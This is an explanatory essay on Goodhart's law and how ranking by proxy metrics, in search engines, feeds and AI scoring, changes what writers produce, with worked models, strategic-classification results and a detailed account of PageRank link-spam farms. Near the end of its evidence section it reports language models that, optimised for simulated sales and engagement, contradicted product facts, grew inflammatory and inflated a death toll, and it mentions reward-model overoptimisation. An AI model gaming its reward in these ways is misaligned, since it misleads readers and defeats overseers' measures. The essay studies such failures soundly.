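# Goodhart's law and automated gatekeepers: how ranking by proxy metrics changes what people write

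## What does Goodhart's law say, and what is an automated gatekeeper?

A cook searches the web for a pancake recipe because she wants the list of ingredients. The page the search engine ranks first has the list, but only after a long essay about the writer's grandmother.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while discussing the money supply. Other writers have since applied it to exams, hospital stays, citation counts in science and software that ranks text.

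The cook wants a useful page. Usefulness is the target here, the quality a ranking should reflect, but nobody can measure it directly for every page on the web. Engineers therefore pick something they can count, such as how many other sites link to a page or how long visitors stay on it. This stand-in is called a proxy. An automated gatekeeper is software that uses proxies to determine which texts people see, or which texts get a good grade or a citation. Examples include search engines, social media feeds, essay-grading programs and AI answer engines, which reply to a question in prose and cite a few pages. Gatekeepers usually compute a score from several measurements, called ranking signals.

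Optimisation pressure is how hard writers push to raise the score; a training process for an AI model can exert it too. A publisher who tries forty versions of a page and keeps whichever ranks best exerts a good deal, while a blogger who never thinks about rankings exerts almost none. Some of this effort helps readers, as when a site makes its slow pages load faster. Gaming is effort that raises the score but doesn't help readers, or harms them. Readers would find it hard to tell from the page alone whether the grandmother essay is gaming, since the writer may simply have wanted to write it.

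Human editors also rely on rough signs of quality, but they can ignore a rule of thumb when it doesn't suit a manuscript. Software applies the same formula to every page until somebody changes it, so a writer who works out the formula can exploit it repeatedly. Drawing on a series of real cases, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

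### Three statements of the law

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could control more directly. They chose monetary aggregates, which are broader or narrower totals of the money in an economy. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) Goodhart described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

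By 1975 many of the relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart grants that the oil shock, the property boom and bust, and the interest-rate swings of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the aggregates the authorities had chosen. He quotes a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

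At a conference in Sydney that year, he turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Some support came later from work by Andersen, reported in *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper. In each of the developed economies Andersen studied, the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the other aggregates.

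Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships seen under the old policy are a poor guide to those under the new one. He considers his law somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities that set the targets. They want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation.

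Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, had meanwhile reached a similar idea. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974, Campbell (1976) offered what he called pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". He argued that the more a social statistic is used in public decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was meant to track.

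Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, elaborate precautions surrounded the vote count and hardly any surrounded the census, yet people trusted only the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. Some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell cites believed that some of these confessions were false. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their quotas were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number.

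The wording that most people quote is that of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the growth of audit in British universities. "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," wrote Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). She took the thought from Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, who had glossed Goodhart's law as the claim that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her illustration was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1: the more everyone expects a student to get one, the less anybody can learn from it about the individual student. There is no cheating in that example. (In Strathern's sentence "target" means the number that people have to hit. That number is the proxy, in the vocabulary used above.)

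People often quote the three as one law, but each is a different claim. Goodhart's concerns a forecast. Two quantities had moved together, but when a central bank tried to control one through the other, they stopped moving together. Economists could see this because both quantities were in the official statistics. No statistical office publishes figures on how useful web pages are, so the link between a search engine's proxy and its target could weaken for a long time before anyone was sure.

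Campbell claims that the more a measure is used, the more corrupt it becomes. Unlike the other two, he adds that the activity being measured also gets worse. A police department that chases its clearance rate ends up with bad statistics and has also let burglars off lightly. For the cook, the first claim would mean that a high rank is weaker evidence of a good recipe, and the second that the recipes themselves have become harder to use. Strathern's version is the most sweeping of the three because it has no "tend to" and doesn't allow for degrees.

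### Four ways for a proxy to fail

None of these sentences gives a mechanism. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In their set-up, a "regulator" (whoever does the choosing) cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts everything whose M reaches some cut-off. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relation between G and M collapse.

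Regressional Goodhart is the simplest type. The metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. A site that ranks recipes by average rating will put good recipes at the top whose first few raters also happened to be generous.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the regulator outside the range where the relation between proxy and goal was observed. The rule may have been too simple all along, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself may change past a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Among recipes of ordinary length, the longer ones may well explain more, but a gatekeeper that favours the very longest will select pages where the cook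 cannot find the oven temperature.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes rather than only selecting, and the intervention itself breaks the connection between metric and goal. A teacher who alters grades changes the metric but not what students have learned. If an editor notices that the best recipes on a site run to 800 words and orders every contributor to write 800, the recipes will reach that length without getting better.

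Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a mistake similar to the editor's. If informative answers are both longer and better, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. They treat this as a generalisation of the regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such failures differently. When the regulator is wrong about the causes but only selects, without intervening, they call the failure regressional or extremal. They reserve the causal label for interventions.

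Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party that has its own goals and knows or guesses the metric. For example, a shop might pay strangers to link to its thin recipe page because it knows that the search engine counts links. Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who exploit a metric unprompted from those the regulator has given a reason to exploit it. They name the second group after a story from colonial India, which they call "supposed". In the story, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

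The four kinds often occur together, but the first two require only that somebody selects. A search engine would encounter them even if no writer had ever heard of search engines. "People game the metrics" fairly describes only the adversarial kind.

### Two points of score, one point of quality

A numerical example illustrates the regressional case. Suppose page quality follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and a page's score is its quality plus a random error. The error averages zero, does not depend on quality, and follows a bell curve of the same width. Suppose also that one page scores two points above average.

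The two extra points are the sum of what quality and error contributed. Because quality and error are independent and vary equally, each contributes one point on average. The page's expected quality is therefore only one point above average, even though nobody has cheated. In general, quality's expected share of the extra points is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The page's expected quality would be 1.5 points above average if error had one third the variance of quality, and half a point above average if error had three times the variance.

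A page's actual quality may be higher or lower than that expectation. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, about 8 in 100 pages with this score are worse than average. A page with this score is better than a page that scored one point above average about 69 times in 100.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Here, that means halving every page's lead over the average before believing it. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect cannot be avoided. I think the two claims are compatible because they are about different things.

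The correction fixes the estimate of each page's quality but doesn't change the order of the pages, because a page with a higher score still has a higher estimate. The order changes only when the error differs from page to page, as when one recipe has three ratings and another has three thousand.

The same arithmetic applies to Goodhart's own evidence. Central banks chose the aggregate with the steadiest record out of several. Some of that steadiness was probably luck that would not last, so the chosen aggregate would have become somewhat less steady even if no bank or household had changed its behaviour. The same effect could explain Andersen's finding about targeted aggregates.

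### How much accuracy is lost

The example gives no reason to discard a proxy as soon as people begin to aim at it, as Strathern's sentence would require if taken literally. Suppose the cook has 100 pages to choose from, with quality and error as before. A page picked at random has average expected quality. The page with the highest score is expected to be about 1.8 points above average, compared with about 2.5 if she could see quality directly. Choosing by the noisy score therefore gives her roughly 70% of the gain that a perfect score would.

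Harder selection does not reverse this. With 10,000 pages, the top scorer's expected quality rises to about 2.7 points above average, compared with 3.9 under a perfect measure. But its score also overstates its quality by more, about 2.7 points, up from about 1.8 in the first case.

That result depends on the error following a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same model, a goal plus an error, and find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. They then consider an error that follows a power law, in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. When the error also has a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the top scores. Near the top of such a ranking, higher-ranked pages would on average be worse, even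 if the score still sorted most pages tolerably well.

The other convenient assumption is independence, which is doubtful in publishing because writers with little to offer may have the most to gain from gaming the metric. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the law without assuming independence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mainly about catastrophic risk, proves a guarantee that needs no assumption about distributions. If a proxy is never off by more than ε on any available option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Suppose a page's score is always within half a point of its quality. The best page then scores at least its quality minus half a point. The top-ranked page scores at least as much as that, and its own quality is at most half a point below its score. The cook who takes the top-ranked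 page therefore gets one that is at most one point worse than the best.

The condition is demanding because the limit on the error has to hold for every page that could appear in the ranking, but engineers can check a score only against pages that exist. According to the same paper, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the options that optimisation reaches. For a search engine, those options include pages that nobody would have written without the ranking.

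## Why does ranking by a proxy change what people write?

A ranking shapes what readers see both by selecting from existing texts and by changing what people write next, because writers notice which texts did well and adjust. A formula that worked well on last year's pages may therefore work badly on pages written with the formula in mind. This is the adversarial variant of the four variants of Goodhart's law.

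### Three writers and some padding

Suppose a search engine scores recipe pages, and a writer can spend each hour either improving the recipe or padding the page. An hour of improving the recipe, such as by testing the oven temperature, adds 1 to the page's score and 1 to its value for the reader. An hour of padding adds 3 to the score but subtracts 0.5 from the value, because the reader has more to scroll past. If the value drops below zero, readers leave.

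Three writers have 4, 7 and 10 hours to spend on their pages. If nobody pads, the pages score 4, 7 and 10, and each score equals the page's value to the reader. An engineer who checked the proxy against readers' opinions at this stage would find no error.

Then the seven-hour writer spends four of her hours on padding. Her page scores 3 + 12 = 15, and its value is 3 − 2 = 1. Her page now ranks above the honest ten-hour writer's, which scores 10 and is worth 10. The formula hasn't changed, but the cook who takes the top result now gets a page worth 1.

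The ten-hour writer can pad too. Each hour she moves from real work to padding raises her score by 2 and lowers the value of her page by 1.5. Her seven-hour rival can't score above 16⅓ without driving readers away, so she needs only a little more than 3 hours and 10 minutes of padding to stay ahead, and her page is still worth about 5¼.

A rival with the same ten hours does far more damage. Whoever pads slightly more ranks first, so each writer has a reason to pad more than the other. They stop at 6⅔ hours of padding because any more would make readers leave. At that point, both pages score 23⅓ and are worth nothing to readers.

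If all three of the original writers pad as far as readers will bear, their pages look like this:

| Hours available | Real work | Padding | Score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1⅓ | 2⅔ | 9⅓ | 0 |
| 7 | 2⅓ | 4⅔ | 16⅓ | 0 |
| 10 | 3⅓ | 6⅔ | 23⅓ | 0 |

The score still ranks the writers correctly and still rises with the amount of real work in the page, so an engineer who checked either would conclude that it was working. But the cook can no longer use it to choose a page, because all three are equally useless to her.

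New writers can also enter because of the ranking. *After One-Click Video* (2026) has a toy model of a video platform that shows each new item to a trial audience and promotes the items that do well. Some producers study the trial and make videos to pass it. If the volume of new content triples and every added item just passes, good content makes up about 7% of the top pool. That figure depends heavily on every added item passing.

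### Rules that applicants can see

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. A school that selected pupils by counting books would soon choose badly, because parents could buy books that nobody reads.

They describe a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant reads the rule and may change his features, but doing so reduces his payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will make changes that turn a rejection into an acceptance if they reduce his payoff by less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

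The game has a simple solution when costs are "separable", which roughly means that every set of features has a cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference, or nothing if the new set has a lower cost. Books fit this description. Contestant can move for free between sets of features with the same cost, so Jury gains nothing by distinguishing between them. Jury can therefore judge applicants only by the cost of their features, and set the threshold high enough to allow for gaming.

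Suppose a school wants to admit only families who own more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. The school should require 140 books to admit exactly the families it wants. A family with 101 books will buy another 39, but a family with 99 would need 41, which would cost more than the place is worth.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn such a bar from labelled examples and get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against gaming. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no efficient algorithm is likely to get very close to that accuracy in every case.

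Jury's payoff counts only accuracy, so it leaves out the money that families with 101 to 139 books all have to spend on books they won't read. Similarly, someone who publishes a good recipe on the web has to pad it to reach the position it deserved without padding.

The same paper includes a spam test on 7,076 short tips about places, half of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Hardt and colleagues chose 15 features and assigned each a value by hand for how much a spammer would lose by changing it. A spammer loses a lot by removing a web address, since the message may have no purpose without it, but little by changing the number of words, because he can write as much or as little as he likes.

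Hardt and colleagues' classifier beat a standard one (a linear support vector machine) even when there was only a little gaming and their assumptions about how hard each feature is to change were partly wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses, and they call the difficulty values they used "rather arbitrary". Their reasoning still applies to other gatekeepers, because a feature that is easy to change, like length, is a poor thing to reward.

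### When a score draws out real work

In that game, every change counts as gaming. But a writer who learns that a search engine ranks clear instructions higher might respond by writing clearer instructions. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) therefore let the person being evaluated choose between kinds of effort, some of which the evaluator wants, and ask when a scoring rule can lead people to choose the kind the evaluator wants.

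Their main example is a student with a fixed amount of time. The teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both. Cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying homework answers from the internet raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points of progress on each piece of work, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points on one of them.

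If only the test counts, the student will cheat, because an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of studying adds 2. If both scores count equally and each point of progress earns one mark, an hour of studying earns 4 marks and an hour of either trick earns 3. The student will then study, even though a trick would raise either score faster.

Whether this can work depends on how quickly each activity raises the scores. To match an hour of studying on both scores, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour. If studying added only 1 point to each score, 20 minutes of each trick would be enough. That would leave 20 minutes for more tricks, so no choice of weights could make studying the best use of the time.

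Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general result about when an evaluation rule can encourage a given kind of effort. If less than an hour of other effort can match an hour of the wanted effort on every feature the evaluator sees, the wanted effort won't appear under any "monotone" rule, meaning a rule under which better features never lower the result. If matching it takes at least an hour, a simple weighted sum of the features is enough to encourage it. A more complicated monotone formula therefore can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

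In the recipe example, 20 minutes of padding add as much to the score as an hour of real work, so no monotone ranking rule based on that score alone will get writers to do real work. The search engine needs another signal, such as the number of readers who come back the next month. Suppose an hour of real work adds 1 to that count and padding adds nothing. Real work then becomes the best use of a writer's time once return visits have more than twice the weight of the old score.

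This lasts until somebody finds a way to fake return visits. If an hour of faking adds 3 to the count, 20 minutes of padding plus 20 minutes of faking match an hour of real work, and once again no set of weights works. Adding signals helps only while it takes a lot of time to fake all of them separately.

Kleinberg and Raghavan make a similar point about a review site that ranks restaurants. A restaurant owner can pay people to write good reviews or to check in at the door, but better food improves both reviews and check-ins.

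The theorem assumes that people respond optimally and that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, which a search engine could only estimate. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers the same question for pass/fail decisions and more general costs of effort. It also allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features.

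### A market with quality and clickbait

Kleinberg and Raghavan model one person facing one evaluator. In publishing, writers also compete with each other, and readers can leave. Some models of competing creators leave out gaming. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), for example, assumes that the platform measures outcomes itself, which excludes direct manipulation, and calls this a standard assumption in work on incentives. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) includes gaming, competition and readers who can leave in one model.

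In the model, two or more creators each make one piece of content, which can vary in quality and in its use of gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline. Readers like quality, which takes a lot of effort to produce, and dislike tricks, which take little or none. Both raise engagement. Readers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, and any reader can leave if the content is worth less to her than her alternative, whose value the model sets at zero.

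The creators first choose their content, all at the same time, knowing how tolerance varies among readers but not which reader will come. A reader then arrives at random. The platform observes her tolerance, excludes anything she would refuse, and recommends whichever remaining item has the highest engagement. She consumes it, and its creator receives 1. Every creator bears their own production costs, whether or not their content is recommended.

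A condition on costs makes gaming the cheaper route. The cost of a bit more gaming, relative to the cost of a bit more quality, must be lower than its effect on engagement relative to quality's effect. Immorlica and colleagues use a simple version based on Twitter:

- the reader's utility is quality − gaming ÷ t + α
- engagement is quality + gaming
- the creator's cost is quality + γ × gaming

Here t is the reader's tolerance, α is what content made with no effort is worth to her, and γ is the price of a unit of gaming. The condition then says that γ is below 1. The recipe example fits this version if a unit of gaming is 20 minutes of padding, which makes γ equal to ⅓, t equal to 6 and α equal to 0. (The one difference is that the recipe writers had fixed hours and these creators pay for what they use.)

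Creators in this game randomise what they make, because a rival could beat predictable content with something slightly more engaging, and the loser would still have spent the effort. The game resembles an auction in which every bidder pays but only one wins. When readers are identical, the effort creators put in equals, on average, what they gain from being recommended.

#### Quality and gaming rise together

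Suppose every reader has the same tolerance for tricks, and a creator's content is more than good enough to keep them. The creator could cut quality a little, spend the savings on tricks and get more engagement for the same money. This works until readers are about to leave or there is no quality left to cut. Beyond that point, more tricks would drive readers away unless quality also rose.

Content with more gaming is therefore at least as good as content with less, as in the table of recipe writers. Clickbait headlines should appear on good articles too. If readers differ in their tolerance for gaming, quality and gaming rise together within each level of tolerance, but not necessarily across all the content on the platform.

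#### Costlier gaming can lower quality

Immorlica and colleagues find that when readers are identical, making tricks harder to use lowers the average quality of what people consume.

A simple version of the model, with two creators and α set to zero, shows why. Each creator spends a random amount, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the platform recommends the content of whoever spent more, so the content readers see received ⅔ on average. Each unit of quality allows a creator t units of gaming, and she uses them all. A unit of quality therefore takes 1 + γt of spending, 1 for the quality itself and γt for the gaming. The average quality of the content readers see is ⅔ divided by (1 + γt).

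For readers with a tolerance of 6, that gives 0.67 if gaming is free, 0.33 if γ is ⅙, and 0.22 if γ is ⅓. Creators spend the same total in each case, but a larger share goes to tricks as γ rises. Engagement ranking matches a platform that could rank directly by quality only when gaming is free. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing the metric could raise quality, because it makes the metric easier to game.

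"Quality" here means the part of the content that takes effort to produce, not its value to readers. In this example, readers are no better off at 0.67 than at 0.22, because creators add tricks until readers' utility is zero. The result also holds only while γ is below 1, meaning that gaming is easier than real work. Above that, creators in the simple version would stop gaming, and average quality would return to 0.67. In this model, a platform that makes gaming somewhat harder therefore lowers average quality, unless gaming becomes harder than real work.

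Even when gaming the ranking takes no effort, quality doesn't benefit much if readers differ widely in how much gaming they tolerate. With N well-separated levels of tolerance, average quality is in some cases at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with ⅔ under quality ranking. This is because a creator who can hope to win only one group in N has little reason to put in more than about 1/N in effort.

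#### Random recommendation can serve readers better

Suppose α is positive, so that content made with no effort is worth something to the reader. If the platform picks at random from whatever the reader would accept, creators gain nothing by working on quality or tricks, so they do neither, and the reader gets α. Under engagement ranking, if gaming takes no effort, creators add tricks until the reader gets zero. If gaming takes effort, she gets a little more on average, but still less than α. If α is zero or negative and readers are identical, they get zero under both systems.

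Random recommendation wins this comparison because it removes the incentive to game the ranking, but it also removes the incentive to improve anything, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of reader in which engagement ranking is better for readers than random recommendation, and others in which it is worse. Engagement ranking can do better when the two kinds of reader have fairly similar levels of tolerance. One likely reason is that content made to keep the less tolerant readers gives the others more than they need to keep reading.

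#### Engagement ranking can yield less engagement

Ranking a fixed set of content by engagement produces the most engagement by definition, but once creators adapt, ranking by quality can produce more. The proof assumes two creators, tricks that take no effort to add, and readers with many different levels of tolerance for those tricks. A creator who adds enough tricks to win tolerant readers loses the others, so in practice each creator aims at one group and puts very little effort into quality. The groups are also too sensitive to tricks for the tricks to make up for the engagement lost to low quality. Under quality ranking, the same content can win every group, so creators compete for the whole audience.

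The difference is modest in the constructed example. As the number of groups grows, the formulas give average engagement of no more than about 0.62 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. When all readers are identical, engagement ranking yields at least as much engagement as quality ranking. In addition, no platform can fully implement quality ranking.

#### What the model leaves out

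To simplify the game, Immorlica and colleagues assume that all creators face the same costs, that each makes one item, and that the platform knows every reader's tolerance and tastes. Their results for mixed audiences mostly also assume that there are two creators and that gaming costs nothing. They leave aside other equilibria, in which some creators give up and the rest compete.

The model's most consequential simplification is probably that readers judge content correctly before they consume it. Their exit limits gaming in the model. But a cook usually discovers that a recipe omits the oven temperature only after she has opened the page and scrolled through it, when the site has already recorded her visit. If readers find out this late, creators can push the content's value to readers below zero.

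The platform in this model also never recommends anything that the reader would rather avoid. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) drops that restriction. Creators in its model cannot game the ranking. They choose only how much effort to make, and they work harder when more people see their work. The platform, which sells advertisements, may show some viewers content that is worth less to them than the attention it takes, because the extra exposure motivates the creator to improve the content for viewers who do like it. Poor recommendations are therefore weak evidence of gaming, since a platform may have chosen them to reward creators.

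### Evidence from tweets, videos and notes

Immorlica and colleagues tested their first result, that quality and gaming rise together, on Twitter data that other researchers had collected. In a survey, 1,730 participants rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4. The tweets were the top ten in each participant's personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by engagement, and the top ten in a chronological feed. Immorlica and colleagues used the anger rating to represent gaming and the number of favourites (the heart button) to represent quality.

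They report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1:

| | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All are positive but small, and all except the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that people use the anger scale differently, which would weaken any correlation that exists.

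The choice of favourites is a bigger problem. A favourite is itself a form of engagement, so if anger makes people press the heart button, angry tweets will collect more favourites whatever their quality, and the table would look much the same. In the engagement feed, the correlation is also higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone. Part of it must come from differences between the two kinds, probably because political tweets are both angrier and more popular. The test is compatible with the model but gives it little support, and it doesn't address the claims about readers' welfare.

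*Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem* (2026) examines whether video channels that feature children get more views for exploiting them. It compares videos from the same channel and year, which removes the advantage of famous channels and old videos. In a comparison covering 23 channel-years, videos with a high level of exploitation drew 44.4% more views than the others. Of the 47 channels with enough variation to compare, 36 showed some advantage for such videos. Creators could learn from their own figures that exploitative videos get more views, but the comparison can't show whether they noticed this or changed what they filmed.

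A change in the reward itself gives better evidence about behaviour. The Chinese platform Weibo began to pay users for notes that correct misinformation, and *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) compares what followed with a projection of earlier trends. More people took part in response to the money, and they wrote many more notes. The quality of the notes, assessed with the help of a model, stayed close to the projection, with no clear sign of decline.

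Average engagement per note, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 1.73 before the change to 1.28 afterwards, while the projection was 2.73. More than two thirds of the gap between the projected and actual figures is a projected rise that didn't happen, so the size of the shortfall depends on how reliable the projection is. Engagement per note may also have fallen because more notes shared the same readers.

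In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using feedback from simulated customers, voters and users. The trained models won more sales, votes and engagement. They also began to contradict product descriptions and use more inflammatory rhetoric, and one post inflated the death toll reported in a news article. Because the audiences were simulated, the results may be a poor guide to how often real readers would reward a false claim. But the same models wrote before and after training, so the change can't be due to worse writers replacing better ones.

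## What happened when search engines counted links?

In the mid-1990s, search engines ranked pages mostly by matching the words of a query to the words on the page. Writers could easily game this signal because they controlled every word on their own pages. Brin and Page (2012) describe the poor results in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of the 1998 paper that presented Google. Only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed its own search page in the top ten results for its name. A search for "Bill Clinton" on one major engine returned a page that held only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks".

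Links looked much harder to fake, because somebody else has to make them. In 1997, a person had little reason to link to a bad pancake recipe, because the link would send her own readers away to it. Other people also had little reason to pay her for a link, since existing search engines made little use of links. In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, other people's links would be a hard feature to change.

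Counting links was flawed from the start because a link records only the opinion of someone who publishes web pages. A cook who tries a pancake recipe and likes it has no say unless she also has a website.

### PageRank and the bored surfer

Google's score for links, PageRank, counts a link for more if it comes from a page that itself has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. Brin and Page define it like this:

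PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The damping factor d is between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. Each score depends on other scores, but a computer can start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the scores barely change. In 1998 this took a few hours for 26 million pages on an ordinary workstation.

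Brin and Page also explain the score through an imaginary "random surfer". She starts on a random page and keeps clicking on links until she gets bored, then starts again on another random page. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding her there. With d at 0.85, she follows a link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. The printed formula gives the first term as 1 − d, but it has to be (1 − d)/N, where N is the number of pages on the web, for the probabilities to add up to one.

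Brin and Page knew that people might try to manipulate the score. They wrote that one variation, which sends the bored surfer to a single page or a chosen group of pages, can make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system in order to get a higher ranking", but they made this claim only about that variation. In a companion technical report, they and two Stanford colleagues considered that businesses might buy links on important sites, but thought the problem was under control because links would cost money.

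### A thousand pages that recommend one

In the standard version, every page gets a small score just for existing, because the bored surfer might land on it. Since anyone can create pages, a spammer can create a thousand and pass their small scores on to the page he wants people to see.

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) works out the best way to arrange links among pages to raise one page's score. Its "spam farm" has one target page and a set of boosting pages. The target scores highest if every boosting page links only to the target, the target links back to some or all of the boosting pages, and any links from outside the farm point to the target.

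Suppose the target links back to all k boosting pages. Call the target's score x, each boosting page's score y, and the score flowing in from outside, after damping, λ. Each boosting page receives the score for existing plus an equal share of what the target passes on. The target receives λ, the score for existing, and whatever the k boosting pages pass on:

- y = (1 − d)/N + dx/k
- x = λ + (1 − d)/N + dky

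Putting the first equation into the second gives x = λ + (1 − d)/N + dk(1 − d)/N + d²x, and solving for x gives

x = [λ + (1 − d)(1 + dk)/N] / (1 − d²)

With 1,000 boosting pages, a damping factor d of 0.85 and no links from outside, the target scores about 460/N, where N is the number of pages on the web. That is about 460 times the average score, which is 1/N if every page on the web has at least one outgoing link. A recipe page that earned links from 20 average pages, each with ten outgoing links, would score about 1.85/N.

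Without the links back to the boosting pages, the target would score only about 128/N, because the surfer would leave the farm instead of circling through it.

A farm only moves score among its own pages. Its 1,001 pages have a total score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the target holds 460/N and each boosting page about 0.54/N. Each additional boosting page adds about 0.46/N to the target, however large the farm already is. The farm's size is limited by the money and time needed to run the pages, including domain fees and hosting.

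Two spammers with farms of 1,000 boosting pages each can raise their targets' scores by working together. If the two targets link to each other and drop their links to the boosting pages, each target's score rises from about 460/N to 851/N. The boosting pages fall to the minimum score, and the targets gain what those pages lose. Adding a third farm of the same size wouldn't raise the targets' scores any further, because the boosting pages are already at the minimum.

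The formula also gives the value of a link from an outside site. Suppose a page on a respected site scores 1,000/N and carries 20 links. Each link passes 42.5/N to its target, as much as 333 more boosting pages would. A spammer would pay for such a link, and the site's owner could add one in a minute.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina say that spammers already used all of these structures widely. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011), a survey of research on search spam, cites a test in which Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank. Eleven of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation. Searchers wouldn't have seen that list, since search engines combine PageRank with the words of the query and remove spam they detect. But the test shows that a score can go wrong first at the top of the ranking, where manipulated pages collect.

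Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objects that good link spammers no longer build farms of interlinked pages and simply get links from as many pages as possible. One likely reason is that a thousand pages that link only to the same target are easy to spot. Links from other people's pages are less conspicuous, but a spammer usually has to write something on those pages to get them.

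### Writing that exists to carry a link

Blog comments were the cheapest place for spammers to put links. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) gives "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" as a typical example. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate of what spammers expected to earn in 2005: about $6 for each sale of Viagra, $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site, and a few dollars for each sale through affiliate programmes, which pay a commission to whoever sent the buyer. Few visitors bought anything, so spammers needed millions of page views to make a profit, and writing thoughtful comments by hand wasn't worth the time.

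People also changed the text of their links. Google treated the words of a link as a description of the page it pointed to, because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. A page could therefore rank for words that appeared nowhere on it. During the 2004 presidential election, bloggers coordinated links with the text "miserable failure", and several search engines then returned George W. Bush's home page as the first result for that phrase. Commercial writers did the same with phrases that shoppers searched for. Lecture slides by Weikum and Spaniol, for example, include a link that reads "free, great deals, cheap, inexpensive, cheap, free". In a milder case, a food blogger linking to her sister's page might replace "my sister's pancakes" with "best easy pancake recipe" to help the page rank for that phrase.

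Site owners also traded links, often on pages of "partners" or "resources" that few people read. Guest posts took more effort. For example, a shop that sells frying pans might offer a food blog a free article about choosing a pan, with a link to the shop. The article may be sound, but the shop gains nothing from making it better than the blogger requires, and readers can't know why it mentions that shop.

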